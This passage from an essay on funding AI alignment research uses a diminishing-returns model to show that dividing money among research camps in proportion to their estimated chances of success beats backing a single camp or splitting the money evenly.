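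This reply is much weaker for alignment camps. Theorists and people who work on current models mostly want the same outcome and disagree about how to reach it, which is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it yet. The argument from diminishing returns still applies. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much money to one area might do only twice as much good.

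Suppose that holds as a general rule, that only one of the three camps' approaches works, and that the funder puts their chances at 60%, 30% and 10%. Giving the whole budget to the favourite would then achieve, on average, 60% of what the right camp could achieve with all the money. An even split would achieve 72%, and dividing the money in proportion to the chances would achieve 77%. Funding the weak agenda as much as the strong one therefore achieves a little less than a proportional split, but much more than backing a single camp.

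If the funder were 98% sure of one camp, backing it alone would yield 98% and the even split would still yield 72%, so the objection would be right. A funder therefore does better to divide money by credibility than to divide it evenly, and Coefficient Giving says it does this between its worldviews. Someone still has to make the 60%, 30% and 10% estimates, and the people best placed to do so are the theorists, the people working on current models and the evaluators.
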